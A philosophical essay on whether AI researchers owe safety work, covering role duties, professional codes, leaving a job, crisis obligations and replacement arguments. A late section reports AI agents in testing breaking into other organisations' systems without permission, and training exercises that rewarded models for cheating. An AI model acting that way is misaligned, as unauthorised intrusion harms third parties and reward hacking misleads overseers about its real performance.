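How convincing this is depends on how long she has been doing the job, which the case leaves out. If she has tested models for ten years while equally able people did nothing, she has done far more than her share, and she doesn't have to stay when her manager asks for one more release. If she started in the spring, she can hardly say that safety work has taken over her life, so her argument for leaving has to rest on her exhaustion. In either case, if she knows of a serious fault that nobody else at the lab could fix in time, she is like the woman on the bank with a second child still in the water, and she should fix it before she leaves.

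## What a professional role adds to the duty

Most of the tester's duties described so far could have arisen without her job. Anyone can owe protection to people they have endangered, make a promise, or be well placed to prevent a disaster. But some of her duties may come from her position, just as the lifeguard had to watch the water because it was his job.

In *Role Obligations* (1994), Michael Hardimon distinguishes roles people sign up for, such as jobs, from roles they are born into, such as daughter or citizen. He argues that a role's function fixes its duties, so a person who takes a job can acquire duties that nobody mentioned at the interview. A nurse has to question a dose that looks ten times too high even if her contract says nothing about doses. Similarly, a safety tester who happens to find a fault in a part of the model she wasn't asked to examine has to report it.

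Simmons objects that a role has no moral force of its own. Any institution, however bad, can create positions and attach duties to them. Suppose a lab appoints a release manager whose job is to publish each model on the announced date, regardless of its test results. If a model fails its tests, his role still requires him to publish it, but that gives him no moral reason to do so. Simmons thinks that when a role does bind someone, its force comes from something else, such as a promise to do the job.

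For people who chose their jobs, the two accounts usually agree, but they may differ about who can cancel a duty. If the tester's duty comes only from her promise to the company, her manager can release her from it by telling her to skip a test. If it comes from the purpose of her job, which is to protect the public, he can't, just as the owner of a swimming pool can't excuse the lifeguard from watching the swimmers. Simmons can reach this result too, because the swimmers got into the water relying on the lifeguard, and their reliance is itself a moral reason for him to keep watching. But then who relies on the tester's work matters much more than her job title.

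### Whether a job can permit what is otherwise wrong

An engineer who trains larger models may say that it is management's job to decide whether to build them and the safety team's job to worry about them. Defence lawyers give a similar answer when people ask how they can represent the guilty.

Arthur Applbaum examined this kind of answer in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999). His main example is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served the king, beheaded him, and kept working through the Terror. Sanson could say that he never murdered anyone and only did an executioner's job of carrying out sentences. Applbaum replies that describing an act in professional terms doesn't make its ordinary description false. When Sanson carried out a sentence, he also killed a person who may have done nothing wrong. Applbaum concludes that if an act would be wrong without the role, the role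 can't ordinarily make it permissible.

A police officer may lock up a suspect overnight, which would be kidnapping if a shopkeeper did it, because laws and courts with authority over everyone involved permit it. An engineer working on superintelligence can't use the same defence, since no such authority has told a lab to build it. Häggström complained that hardly anybody at risk had agreed to it.

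David Luban, in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), set out what a better defence would need. A lawyer must show that her duty requires the act, that her role requires the duty, that the institution requires the role, and that the institution is a good one. Luban thinks a weak justification for the institution can't excuse serious wrongs committed on its behalf. The engineer would struggle with the last step, because people dispute the usual justification for his lab, that somebody worse would otherwise build the technology. He may also fail at an earlier step. He can reasonably leave safety to the safety team if that team can stop a release, as a defence lawyer can leave the decision to a judge, but not if the team can only write memos.

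### What three professional codes require

Professional societies have tried to write down what their members owe the public. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted its present code in 2018. According to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), the ACM wanted to put people who work in computing on a par with doctors and lawyers. ACM (2018) treats the public good as the paramount consideration. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) both require members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". The codes differ more in what they require when that safety is at risk.

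| | ACM | IEEE | NSPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting danger | Report any signs of risk that might lead to harm. If leaders don't act, whistle-blowing may be necessary. | Promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public. | If someone overrules you and this endangers life or property, notify your employer or client and any other appropriate authority. |
| Refusing work | Your own ethical judgement is the final guide. The best option may be not to build the system. | No clause on refusing dangerous work. | Don't complete or sign plans that break engineering standards. If the employer insists, notify the authorities and withdraw. |
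| Who must comply | Members, though the code is meant to guide everyone in computing. | Members. | Members. Engineers must also obey state registration law. |
| Enforcement | Penalties up to expulsion. | Anyone may report a member, and IEEE can impose sanctions. | State boards enforce their own rules and can revoke a licence. |

Many of the clauses are prohibitions. Members may not falsify data or mislead people about what a system can do, and NSPE forbids engineers to approve work outside their competence. Other clauses require members to act, usually by reporting a danger. A tester who finds a serious fault and doesn't report it has failed to do what all three societies ask of her, even though she has broken no promise and told no lie.

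NSPE has the strictest rule about refusing work, but it depends on having standards to break. A structural engineer asked to approve a beam that is too thin can point to a building code. A tester asked to approve a model may be able to point only to her own company's safety policy, which the company can rewrite, as Anthropic did in February 2026. ACM's rule is vaguer but covers more. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, ACM wants people to reassess it frequently or not deploy it. That would count against a lab that tested a model once and never reassessed it, but it wouldn't stop a lab that kept testing from deploying even an extremely dangerous model.

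Putting public safety first can therefore require a researcher to refuse work, but none of the three codes requires her to take up safety research. ACM expects members to use their skills for the benefit of society, but someone who writes software for ambulances already meets that expectation. It also obliges people who cause unintended harm to undo or reduce it as far as they can. Like the duty of the builder who dug the trench, this obligation applies only to people who contributed to the harm.

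One ACM clause comes closer, giving computing professionals a duty to ensure that someone develops proper standards of care for a computer system that has become part of society's infrastructure and lacks them. AI systems are increasingly part of that infrastructure, and nobody yet has good standards for the most capable ones. But the clause addresses leaders in particular, and a profession can divide the duty among its members. Architects as a group should see that cities get the fire regulations they need, but most architects can go on designing houses. An AI researcher might do her part by reviewing a draft standard or giving a safety team the data it needs. This looks like an imperfect duty, and a fairly light one for most people.

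AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, has adapted ACM's code for its own members, mostly by replacing "computing professional" with "AI professional". So an AI researcher who joins either society accepts much the same duties, though she doesn't have to join either.

A researcher who does join ACM has little to fear from breaking its rules. Under the procedure ACM had in 2022, a complainant normally had 180 days to report a violation, and the chief executive and the chair of the ethics committee could decline to consider any complaint. If a case reached ACM's full council, three-quarters of all council members had to vote for a penalty. The most severe penalty was expulsion, and an expelled member could keep working as a researcher.

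A licensing board can revoke an engineer's licence. Missouri did this to two engineers responsible for the design of the Hyatt Regency hotel walkways in Kansas City, which collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people. No state can do the same to AI researchers, because they are not licensed.

Codes might still be useful if they helped people to decide well. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested this in 2018 by giving ethical scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the ACM's code, and found no detectable difference between their answers and those of the other participants. This is a reason not to expect much from the document alone. Reading a code before answering a questionnaire is weak training, though, and regular practice with real cases might work better.

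### Whether AI research is a profession

The missing licence is part of a larger objection that AI research isn't a profession at all. Medicine has a recognised course of training, an examination, a licence, and a body that can stop a bad doctor from practising. A frontier lab can hire a physicist, a mathematician and a self-taught programmer to work on the same model without requiring any common training or oath.

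They may not have studied ethics either. In an undated post that discusses events of 2018, PhD students at SAIL, Stanford University's AI laboratory, wrote that nobody had explicitly taught them the ethics of their research, although such teaching was already normal in law, medicine and engineering. The post links to a list of more than 200 courses on technology and ethics, but a student could easily miss them.

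The same is true in mathematics. In *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, Chiodo (2026) describes how he began teaching ethics at Cambridge. Before a careers fair in 2015, he spent nine minutes warning his students to think about who would use the tools they made. Several told him they had never heard a faculty member discuss such things seriously. He has taught a course on ethics since 2016, but it is optional, has no exam, and isn't an official part of any degree.

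Older professions can also revise their rules as technology changes. The British Institution of Civil Engineers overhauled its code of conduct in April, partly because of AI (ICE, 2026). An engineer who designs a bridge with the help of a language model may therefore have clearer professional rules than the people who trained the model.

AI research's lack of professional institutions doesn't show that AI researchers lack professional duties. Nobody licenses babysitters, and most have never read a code of conduct, but a babysitter who goes to the cinema while the children are asleep has done something wrong. She told the parents she would look after the children, and the parents went out because they believed her.

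Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, treats it as obvious that AI designers owe the public the same concern for safety as architects and aircraft engineers do. It offers one good reason, from the philosophers Lode Lauwaert and Ann-Katrien Oimann, who argue that AI developers have to think even more carefully than other designers about unwanted effects because they are handing decisions over to a technology that is often impossible to predict. The public also has to trust the people who can inspect a model's training because it can't do so itself, just as passengers can't inspect a jet engine.

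Even among engineers, the duty doesn't depend entirely on licensing. In one case that NSPE put to its ethics board, an engineer worked for a company whose managers had no engineering degrees. She had no authority over them, and state law didn't require her to sign the documents in question. NSPE repeated that an engineer's most basic obligation is to put public safety first.

Expertise and reliance seem to be enough to create some duties. A researcher should be competent at the work she does, honest about its limits, and willing to report dangers to people who can't see them. How much she owes people depends on how much they rely on her. If a government reads her safety report before deciding whether to allow a release, she owes the government great care. A colleague whose unfinished experiment nobody will use owes the public less.

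But expertise and reliance don't oblige anyone to make a career of safety, just as an engineer who makes lifts needn't become a lift inspector. Showing that an AI researcher must move into safety work requires the rescue argument or something like it.

The missing institutions do make one practical difference by making a researcher's refusal easier to get around. If a licensed engineer refuses to sign unsafe drawings, her employer has to find another licensed engineer, who is bound by the same rule and could lose his licence for signing. Each engineer's refusal is more effective because the others have to refuse too. When a tester at a frontier lab refuses to approve a model, her manager can ask anyone else at the lab to approve it. A licence for people who approve the release of powerful models would make their refusals more effective, even if nobody else in the field needed one.

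### What AI researchers think they owe

A group without a licensing board could still share a sense of its obligations. The most detailed evidence on whether AI researchers do comes from an old survey, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 replied. Of these, 68% thought AI safety should have a higher priority, and 59% thought research institutions should discuss the ethical implications of risky work before publishing it.

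Many of them also said they would refuse some kinds of work. If their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. These are predictions about a hypothetical case, and it is easier to say you would resign than to do it. Academics were also more likely than other researchers to reply, so the results may be less representative of staff at companies.

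In the same survey, only 15% of respondents called themselves very familiar with AI safety, which the questionnaire described as having worked on it. Since 68% wanted safety to have a higher priority, at least 53% wanted this without claiming to have done such work. They weren't necessarily being hypocritical, since a doctor can think that her country needs more psychiatrists and remain a surgeon. But it suggests that most of them saw safety as the field's duty rather than as a personal duty to change jobs.

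Later surveys point the same way. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 and found that about 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals may seek power because it is useful for nearly any goal. A researcher could agree with both statements and still expect somebody else to do the work. Asking respondents whether they would be doing wrong by never working on safety would be more informative.

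Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven practitioners and collected 51 survey responses for *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*. They found that organisations often fail to turn ethical guidelines into everyday procedures. They recruited partly through their own contacts, and only three survey respondents (about 6%) were AI developers, so the study is weak evidence about frontier labs. Still, a researcher who wants to report a danger needs to know whom to tell, which she can't learn from a general principle.

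### How to leave

Established professions also have rules on when a member may stop working for someone. Rule 1.16 of the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct* lets a lawyer drop a client for any reason if this won't significantly harm the client's interests. She may withdraw despite such harm if the client insists on something she finds repugnant, or for other good cause. She must withdraw if staying would make her break the law, or if her physical or mental condition seriously impairs her work. A court can order her to continue. When she withdraws, she must take reasonable steps to protect the client, such as giving notice, allowing time to find another lawyer, and handing over the client's papers.

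Medicine has similar rules. The American Medical Association expects a doctor who stops treating a patient to give enough notice for the patient to find someone else, and to help with the transfer where appropriate. In American law, a doctor who simply stops while the patient still needs care may be liable for abandonment. (Epidemics raise the further question of whether doctors may leave at all.)

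Professions responsible for people's lives and liberty let their members leave, so it would be odd if AI research didn't. Their rules also treat conscience and illness as ordinary reasons for leaving. The exhausted tester can cite illness, and if she is too tired to notice faults, the lawyers' rule would require her to stop.

The comparison is imperfect, because a client knows who his lawyer is and can hire another. The people a safety tester protects have never heard of her. Only her employer can replace her, and her employer may have found her reports inconvenient. Giving notice to her manager is therefore not enough to protect the public. She also has to make sure that what she knows doesn't leave with her. A reasonable handover might include these steps:

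- She gives enough notice for the lab to find and train a successor.
- She finishes any test that an imminent release depends on, or hands it to a named colleague.
- She writes down the faults that nobody has fixed, the weaknesses in her tests, and anything she suspects but hasn't been able to prove.
- She corrects any earlier approval that she no longer trusts.
- She makes sure that people who rely on her results, including any outside reviewers, know who is now responsible for them.

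How much notice the tester gives should depend on how hard she is to replace. If the lab needs a month to hire someone and another to train him, two weeks is too short and two months is about right. But a doctor who has given fair notice may leave even if the patient never looks for another doctor, and the tester should be free to do the same. If her manager does nothing for two months and then asks her to stay for one more release, he is responsible for the resulting gap.

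A tester who leaves a lab shouldn't take confidential documents with her, so it matters who has her notes. Her manager can ignore them if he has the only copy, so she could also send them to the colleagues who will run the next tests and to whichever committee approves releases. The rules of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) would also forbid her to take part in an opposing interest on a project she had specialized knowledge of from a former employer, unless everyone concerned agreed. That rule is fair in a dispute between two builders, but in AI it could let a lab stop its former testers from reviewing its models for an independent institute, where their knowledge might be most useful.

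A researcher sometimes can't give two months' notice. If her lab orders her to falsify a report, working out her notice might mean helping with the deception. Lawyers in this position have to withdraw, but they still have to give the client his papers. Similarly, the researcher may leave the same day, provided she first sends her list of unfixed faults to the people who will have to deal with them.

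## Whether a crisis makes the duty stricter

Two months' notice is a reasonable rule for ordinary times. Many people at frontier labs think these are not ordinary times, and a manager who wants the tired tester to stay may tell her that nobody should walk out during a crisis.

A crisis can change what people must or may do in three ways. It can add a duty. If a river floods a town, a schoolteacher who owns a boat has to fetch her stranded neighbours, though rescuing people was never her job. It can also remove an exception, so that a firefighter who would normally be free to take her holiday has to cancel it. And it can permit something that is normally wrong, so that a man whose house is under water may break into a locked shop to get life jackets for his children. The first two changes could require a safety researcher to keep working. A company that wants to build something dangerous because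 its rivals are doing so has to rely on the third, which is much harder to justify.

### Doctors in epidemics

In its first code of ethics, adopted in 1847, the American Medical Association (AMA) told doctors to keep working during an epidemic "even at the jeopardy of their own lives". Earlier doctors had not always done so. According to *Pandemic Ethics and the Duty of Care* (2022), a report by the AMA's ethics council, many fled the Black Death, and those who stayed did so out of religious devotion or because civic leaders paid them.

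Ruderman, Tracy and colleagues (2006) report in *On pandemics and the duty to care* that the AMA removed this clause in the 1970s. One explanation they mention is that, since about 1950, people had believed medicine had beaten infectious disease. The Canadian Medical Association kept the same wording for only four years, adopting it in 1922, after the influenza pandemic, and dropping it in its next revision in 1926.

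The duty returned during the AIDS epidemic. Many doctors in the 1980s objected to treating patients with HIV, and the AMA told them they could not refuse a patient they were competent to treat solely because of the infection. In 2004, after the terrorist attacks of 2001 and the SARS outbreak of 2003, the AMA adopted a broader rule that doctors must provide urgent care in disasters even at greater than usual risk to their own lives, but should also consider whether they will still be able to treat people later.

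COVID-19 led to another revision. According to AMA's *Opinions of the Council on Ethical and Judicial Affairs* (2023), the association's delegates voted in 2022 to add that the duty to treat "is not absolute". In exceptional circumstances, a doctor with a compelling personal obligation may limit her part in the response, provided that her hospital has found another way to look after the patients. The duty is stronger if her skills are exactly what the emergency requires, and if patients have few alternatives. (In May 2026, AMA's online code still showed the text without this amendment.)

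So American doctors began with a duty that had no stated limit and now have something close to the moderate view. Under the current rule, the exceptions still apply in a crisis but are harder to use. A doctor whose mother is ill can normally take leave and let the hospital arrange cover, but in an epidemic she may have to wait until somebody can replace her.

### What the duty rests on

Ruderman and colleagues wrote after the SARS epidemic, in which about 30% of reported cases were among health workers. Citing the ethicist Chalmers Clark, they gave three reasons to think that doctors and nurses owe more than other people in an outbreak: they have special skills, they accepted some risk when they chose the work, and society supports their profession on the understanding that they will turn up.

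A crisis can add duties for people who have the skill to help. In a 2004 report that accompanies the AMA's *8.3 Physicians’ Responsibilities in Disaster Response & Preparedness* (2022), the ethics council argued that a person's obligation to help is stronger when the need is greater, when she is closer to it and better able to meet it, and when less other help is available. Its example was an off-duty lifeguard, who has a greater obligation to rescue a drowning person than an occasional swimmer has. She doesn't have to act while everyone is safe. Even in a crisis, skilled people are obliged to make only useful sacrifices, and the council thought that doctors shouldn't have to run a risk greater than the benefit they can provide.

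The second reason depends on what people knew when they joined. People who train as doctors know that some patients are infectious, but they may not have foreseen a new disease. The council suggested that doctors who faced unknown risks in the attacks of 2001 had gone beyond their duty, and that similar conduct was now becoming part of it. If that is right, an act that once went beyond duty can become part of it once the profession has had time to prepare.

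Society's support is a reason for the duty only while society provides it. A hospital that sends nurses into a fever ward without masks has failed to give them the support it owes. In the first of its 2022 reports, the ethics council listed protective equipment and sensible staffing among what hospitals owe their workers, but concluded that the duty to treat "ultimately overrides the failure of institutions or society". The amendment that delegates adopted later that year doesn't repeat that conclusion.

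Many doctors would disagree with the council. *Duty to treat and perceived risk of contagion during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Isaksson Rø, Magelssen and colleagues, 2022) reports on a questionnaire sent to 2,316 Norwegian doctors in December 2020, of whom 1,639 replied. Of those under 70, 60.2% agreed at least to some degree that doctors are obliged to risk infection when patients need care. Only 42.0% thought they had to provide care even if their employer couldn't supply enough protective equipment.

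Accepting an obligation is also different from being willing to act on it. *Differences in and Factors Related to Willingness to Provide Care to Patients* surveyed 385 staff of long-term care facilities, nearly half of them caregivers. Of these staff, 30.9% were willing to look after people with suspected or confirmed COVID-19, 40.4% were unwilling, and the rest had no comment. Willing staff most often cited professional responsibility, and unwilling staff most often cited a lack of expertise. Requiring people to come in may help a little. In *Characterizing hospital workers' willingness to report to duty in an influenza pandemic*, 28% of staff at a large American city hospital said they were unlikely to respond to a pandemic if asked, and 18% if required.

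These surveys can't show what anyone ought to do, and people may behave better or worse than they predict. But relying on everyone's courage is dangerous. *Factors associated with motivation and hesitation to work among health professionals* mentions a hospital in China that stopped functioning during SARS because so many of its workers stayed away. The AMA's council proposed recruiting teams of volunteers in advance, training them for particular threats, and paying them for the risk. Other doctors would then mainly need to know where to send their patients.

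### How a frontier lab differs from a fever ward

Like doctors, safety researchers have rare skills, and most of them chose the work knowing that it concerned a serious danger. But the comparison is weak in other respects. According to *When Pestilence Prevails … Physician Responsibilities in Epidemics* (2004), doctors came to accept the duty to treat once they saw a risk of infection, had a professional body to promote the duty, and worked for a public that relied on it. AI researchers have no body with the standing of the American Medical Association. The public relies on somebody to test the models, but society hasn't given AI researchers a licence in return for a promise to keep working during a crisis.

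The two jobs also put different people at risk. A doctor on an infectious ward may die because she went to work. A tester's job isn't unusually dangerous to her, because a model that kills everyone would kill her even if she had resigned. She gives up time, and perhaps her health, so we can learn little about her duty from the long argument over how much danger a doctor must face. A doctor also accepts the risks of her profession mainly for herself, whereas someone who joins a frontier lab may be accepting a risk on behalf of eight billion people who didn't choose it.

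Doctors don't cause epidemics. If every doctor in a city went home, the disease would continue and the patients would be worse off, whereas a frontier lab would stop training models if everyone there went home. A better comparison might be a doctor whose employer breeds a deadly virus, hoping to develop a vaccine before a careless rival lets its own strain escape. If the virus gets out, she has a strong duty to treat the people who fall ill, but the emergency doesn't give her a duty to help breed the next strain.

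Doctors can also add to the danger, to a lesser extent, by passing on the infection. Of the Norwegian doctors, 63.9% worried at least somewhat about infecting their families, and 42.8% about infecting patients. The AMA's council accepted that the need to protect others may limit the duty to treat. A surgeon with a highly contagious disease should stay out of the operating theatre, even if the hospital is short of surgeons.

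A crisis strengthens both the duty to help and the duty not to do harm. Suppose a researcher decides that AI is twice as dangerous as she had thought. Her tests are now worth roughly twice as much, but any part of her work that speeds up the technology also does twice as much harm. If the harm was greater than the benefit before, it still is. The crisis does change how she should weigh the good she can do against her own interests, because her salary and hobbies matter no more than they did last year. It can therefore remove exceptions that rest on those interests, but not the exceptions for work that is useless, misleading or harmful.

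### Supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer gives the best-known account of how an emergency can permit what is normally forbidden. He thinks that armies must not deliberately kill civilians, except in what he calls, borrowing Churchill's phrase, a "supreme emergency". The danger must be both imminent and extraordinarily grave, such as the enslavement or extermination of a people. An ordinary defeat isn't grave enough, however close it is, and a terrible threat that is still far away leaves time to try something else. Because he requires imminence, Walzer is stricter than a threshold deontologist who considers only the size of the harm.

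Walzer thought Britain might have met both conditions early in the Second World War, when it faced Nazi Germany alone and bombers were its only weapon that could reach the enemy. Bombing German cities might then have been permissible. But the emergency ended long before the bombing reached its height, and he condemned the raids carried out after it had passed. He also thought that leaders who rightly break such a rule still bear guilt for doing so.

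A frontier lab might use this argument to defend risking the lives of people who haven't agreed to the risk. It would say that a reckless competitor is about to build superintelligence, and that only a careful company can prevent a disaster, by building it first. Human extinction is certainly grave enough, but to show that the danger is imminent, the lab would need evidence that a particular competitor is close, not just a belief that somebody will build superintelligence eventually.

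A lab would also have to show that building the technology makes the disaster less likely, because its releases can speed up the competitor it fears. Britain's bombing of Germany may not have done much good, but it didn't make Germany stronger.

The lab should also have no better option. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that the world would benefit if the industry adopted a lawful and verifiable way of coordinating its pace as soon as possible. A company that believes this can't easily claim that racing is its only remaining option. It can fairly reply that no such arrangement exists yet and that it can't create one alone, but it is then obliged to work hard for one.

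Another objection is that a lab in a race can find a new emergency whenever it wants one. A lab might stay six months ahead of its nearest competitor and release a model every six months for ten years. Before each of those 20 releases, it could say that the competitor is about to catch up. Even if this were true every time, the exception would have replaced the rule. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 described its staff as "locked in a race to get there first" and said they believed that no rival would act as responsibly as they would (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Several companies can believe this about each other indefinitely.

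Walzer faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. He wrote that they had made supreme emergency a permanent condition, because each side could destroy the other at any time. He thought it was immoral to threaten to destroy whole cities, but reluctantly accepted deterrence because he saw no practical alternative. He added that countries must look for a way out and take some risks to find one. Even this concession offers the labs only limited support, because deterrence is supposed to work without anyone using the weapons, while a lab that wins the race will have built the thing it feared.

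A lasting danger can still be real. Much of the Netherlands has been at risk of flooding for centuries, but the Dutch don't treat every winter as a reason to suspend the law. They pay engineers to maintain the dykes, and the engineers take holidays. If the danger from AI is going to last for decades, safety work needs shifts, deputies and enough staff, so that it doesn't depend on one exhausted tester.

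### When the reason for an exception runs out

Someone who relies on an emergency to justify her work ought to be able to say what would end it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, could say what would end his. He disliked the idea of making an atomic bomb, but he feared that Hitler would get one and thought that only the threat of retaliation could stop him from using it. Early in 1944 he joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up their own attempt. He no longer had a reason to be there, so he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

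Rotblat described all this in a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, and tried to explain why his colleagues stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed with him but feared damaging their careers. The hope of ending the war sooner was a serious reason, but it differed from the fear of a German bomb and needed its own defence. Walzer didn't think Japan in 1945 posed the kind of threat that makes a supreme emergency.

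By the time he wrote the essay, Rotblat had also come to doubt his original reason. He thought that Hitler, facing defeat in his bunker, might have ordered the destruction of London whatever the Allies did in return. His justification may therefore have been weak from the start, but it would still have been right for him to leave when he did, because people can recognise that a reason no longer applies without first deciding how good it was.

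An AI researcher is unlikely to get such clear news. Rotblat was worried about a single enemy, which either had a bomb project or didn't. Her company has several competitors, which publish some of their results and hide others, and a new one may appear next year. But she can still decide what evidence would change her mind. If she is at the lab only because of the race, she might plan to reconsider if her company gains a two-year lead or the main competitors accept enforceable limits. Anthropic's remaining promise to delay if it has a clear lead is a similar condition. An employee who works there because of the competition should expect the company to honour that promise, and should notice if she is given a new reason to carry on.

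### What the labs asked of their staff in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some training while they investigated. Neither stopped developing stronger models, and Nolan reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training one significantly more powerful than any it had released.

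Anthropic has described what it asked of its employees after the incidents. The company halted outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and briefly halted its internal ones. For several weeks, it also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. By the end of August, it had resumed the tests with closer monitoring and restarted most of the training, but some of the riskiest exercises still needed human review.

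The larger demands on staff came before the incidents. In early April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, and this effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left the teams that train new models to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

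Anthropic's response looks much like that of a well-run hospital in an epidemic. It spread the burden over many people, chose at least some with relevant skills, dropped other work to make room for theirs, and specified the conditions under which they could return to their usual work. An engineer who can secure a server has little reason to refuse a few months of this. She gives up some time on a project she may prefer, and her new work does very little to make the models more capable. But her moral duty doesn't come from her employer's instruction. If the company had told her to spend those months making the next model better at hacking, calling it an emergency would not have obliged her to agree.

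Anthropic admits that the effort also paid too little attention to tests of its models, especially those that outside organisations ran, and the July incidents happened in a test of that kind. Adding people in a crisis doesn't help much if they all overlook the same problem, so someone who understands the tests and has time to think about them may help more than another dozen engineers working late.

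Another measure from the same spring is even more relevant to a tired tester. Anthropic's teams were producing new training exercises faster than its reviewers could check them, and some of the exercises rewarded models for cheating. In April the company froze all changes to the exercises for about a month. Their writers spent the time testing and repairing them, and reviewers had to approve each repaired exercise before anyone could use it again. This work uncovered problems in more than 10% of the exercises, though human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automatic checks as false alarms.

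A frontier lab decides when to train and release its models, so it can delay work while its staff catch up, whereas a hospital can't stop the sick from arriving. The lab should therefore postpone the release or move other people onto an exhausted tester's work before it asks her to cancel her leave. If it has done what it can and still needs her for six weeks to deal with a particular fault, she should probably stay that long. If the release is going ahead on the planned date and nobody else's work has changed, she can give the usual notice and go.

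## Whether one researcher's choice to stay or leave changes anything

When the tired tester leaves, her lab will probably hire somebody else. A capabilities researcher may say that his work therefore does no harm, because another engineer would do it if he stopped, whereas a safety researcher may say that she has to stay, because her successor would care less. *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a forum thread that opens with a plea for lab staff to quit, includes a reply that combines the two arguments. Its writer puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at over 50%, but expects anyone who quits to be replaced by someone almost as good at improving AI and much less worried about it, which would mean that humanity is probably better off if the worried people stay.

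### The replacement argument as a sum

The argument is easier to check as a piece of arithmetic with five quantities:

- *b* is the risk that a person's safety work removes.
- *h* is the risk that her work adds, for example by making the product easier to sell.
- *r* is the chance that the lab refills her post.
- *q* is the good her replacement would do, as a share of hers.
- *k* is the harm her replacement would do, as a share of hers.

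If she stays, she lowers the risk by *b* − *h*. If she leaves, there is a chance *r* that someone else lowers it by *qb* − *kh*. On average, staying therefore lowers the risk by *b*(1 − *rq*) − *h*(1 − *rk*) more than leaving does.

Suppose her work does twice as much good as harm, so that *b* is 1 and *h* is 0.5. If she leaves, the lab has a 90% chance of replacing her with someone who would do 80% as much good and just as much harm. Staying then lowers the risk by 0.28 − 0.05, or 0.23. Now suppose that *h* is 1 and the replacement would do 95% as much good and 80% as much harm. The reduction becomes 0.145 − 0.28, or −0.135, so she would do better to leave. These numbers are invented and show only that the sign can change. A real researcher would struggle to estimate any of the five quantities well enough to know whether staying would lower or raise the risk.

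The sum can also justify some morally unattractive jobs. If *h* is 2 in the first example, her work does twice as much harm as good, but the risk is still 0.08 lower if she stays, because her replacement would do nearly all of the harm anyway. Williams's George could defend taking the weapons job in the same way. Anyone who finds this hard to accept can look for something missing from the sum, or deny that the right question is how much difference one person's choice makes.

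### What the sum leaves out

The comparison should also include what a researcher and her replacement would otherwise be doing. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined a hundred miners trapped in a flooding shaft. Four people can raise them by standing on a platform. One of the four could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people by herself, and a fifth person would then take her place. If she credited herself with saving a quarter of the miners, she would stay on the platform, and the ten others would die needlessly. Parfit thought she should go. Similarly, a tester with an equally good successor ought to look for useful work that nobody else will do. But if her successor comes from an independent group that checks the labs' models, and the group can't replace him, his move leaves a vacancy where he was more useful.

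People who say that they make no difference sometimes mean only that their contribution is tiny. Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* discusses both this excuse and the excuse that someone else would do the same thing anyway. In its best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. A bandit who steals a whole bowl plainly harms somebody. But if each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, the villagers all still go hungry, though none of them can notice what any one bandit took. Glover concluded that a small share of a harm still counts in proportion to its size. By this reasoning, an engineer who adds one in a hundred million to the risk of human extinction has done something as bad as causing 80 deaths. Glover allowed that the excuse about replacement sometimes works,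 but thought that people who use it forget side effects, such as the example they set.

Parfit considered a case in which two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit replied that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. He held responsible the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which in this case is both gunmen. At a frontier lab, that group might be the 300 engineers without whom the company couldn't train its next model. But if thousands of outsiders could take over their jobs tomorrow, those 300 couldn't prevent the harm even by acting together.

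A large group is usually harder to replace than one person. Suppose that 300 capabilities researchers do no safety work, that each adds one unit of risk, and that any replacement would add as much. If the lab has a 90% chance of replacing each person who leaves, each researcher calculates that leaving would remove 0.1 units, for a total of 30 across the group. But if they all left in the same month and the lab could refill only 30% of the posts, they would remove 210 units. Each person's calculation is correct only if everyone else stays.

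By the same reasoning, a walkout by safety staff is more dangerous. With the first set of numbers for the tester, the loss from each departure rises from 0.23 to 0.41 when *r* falls from 0.9 to 0.3. A walkout helps only if it makes the company change course.

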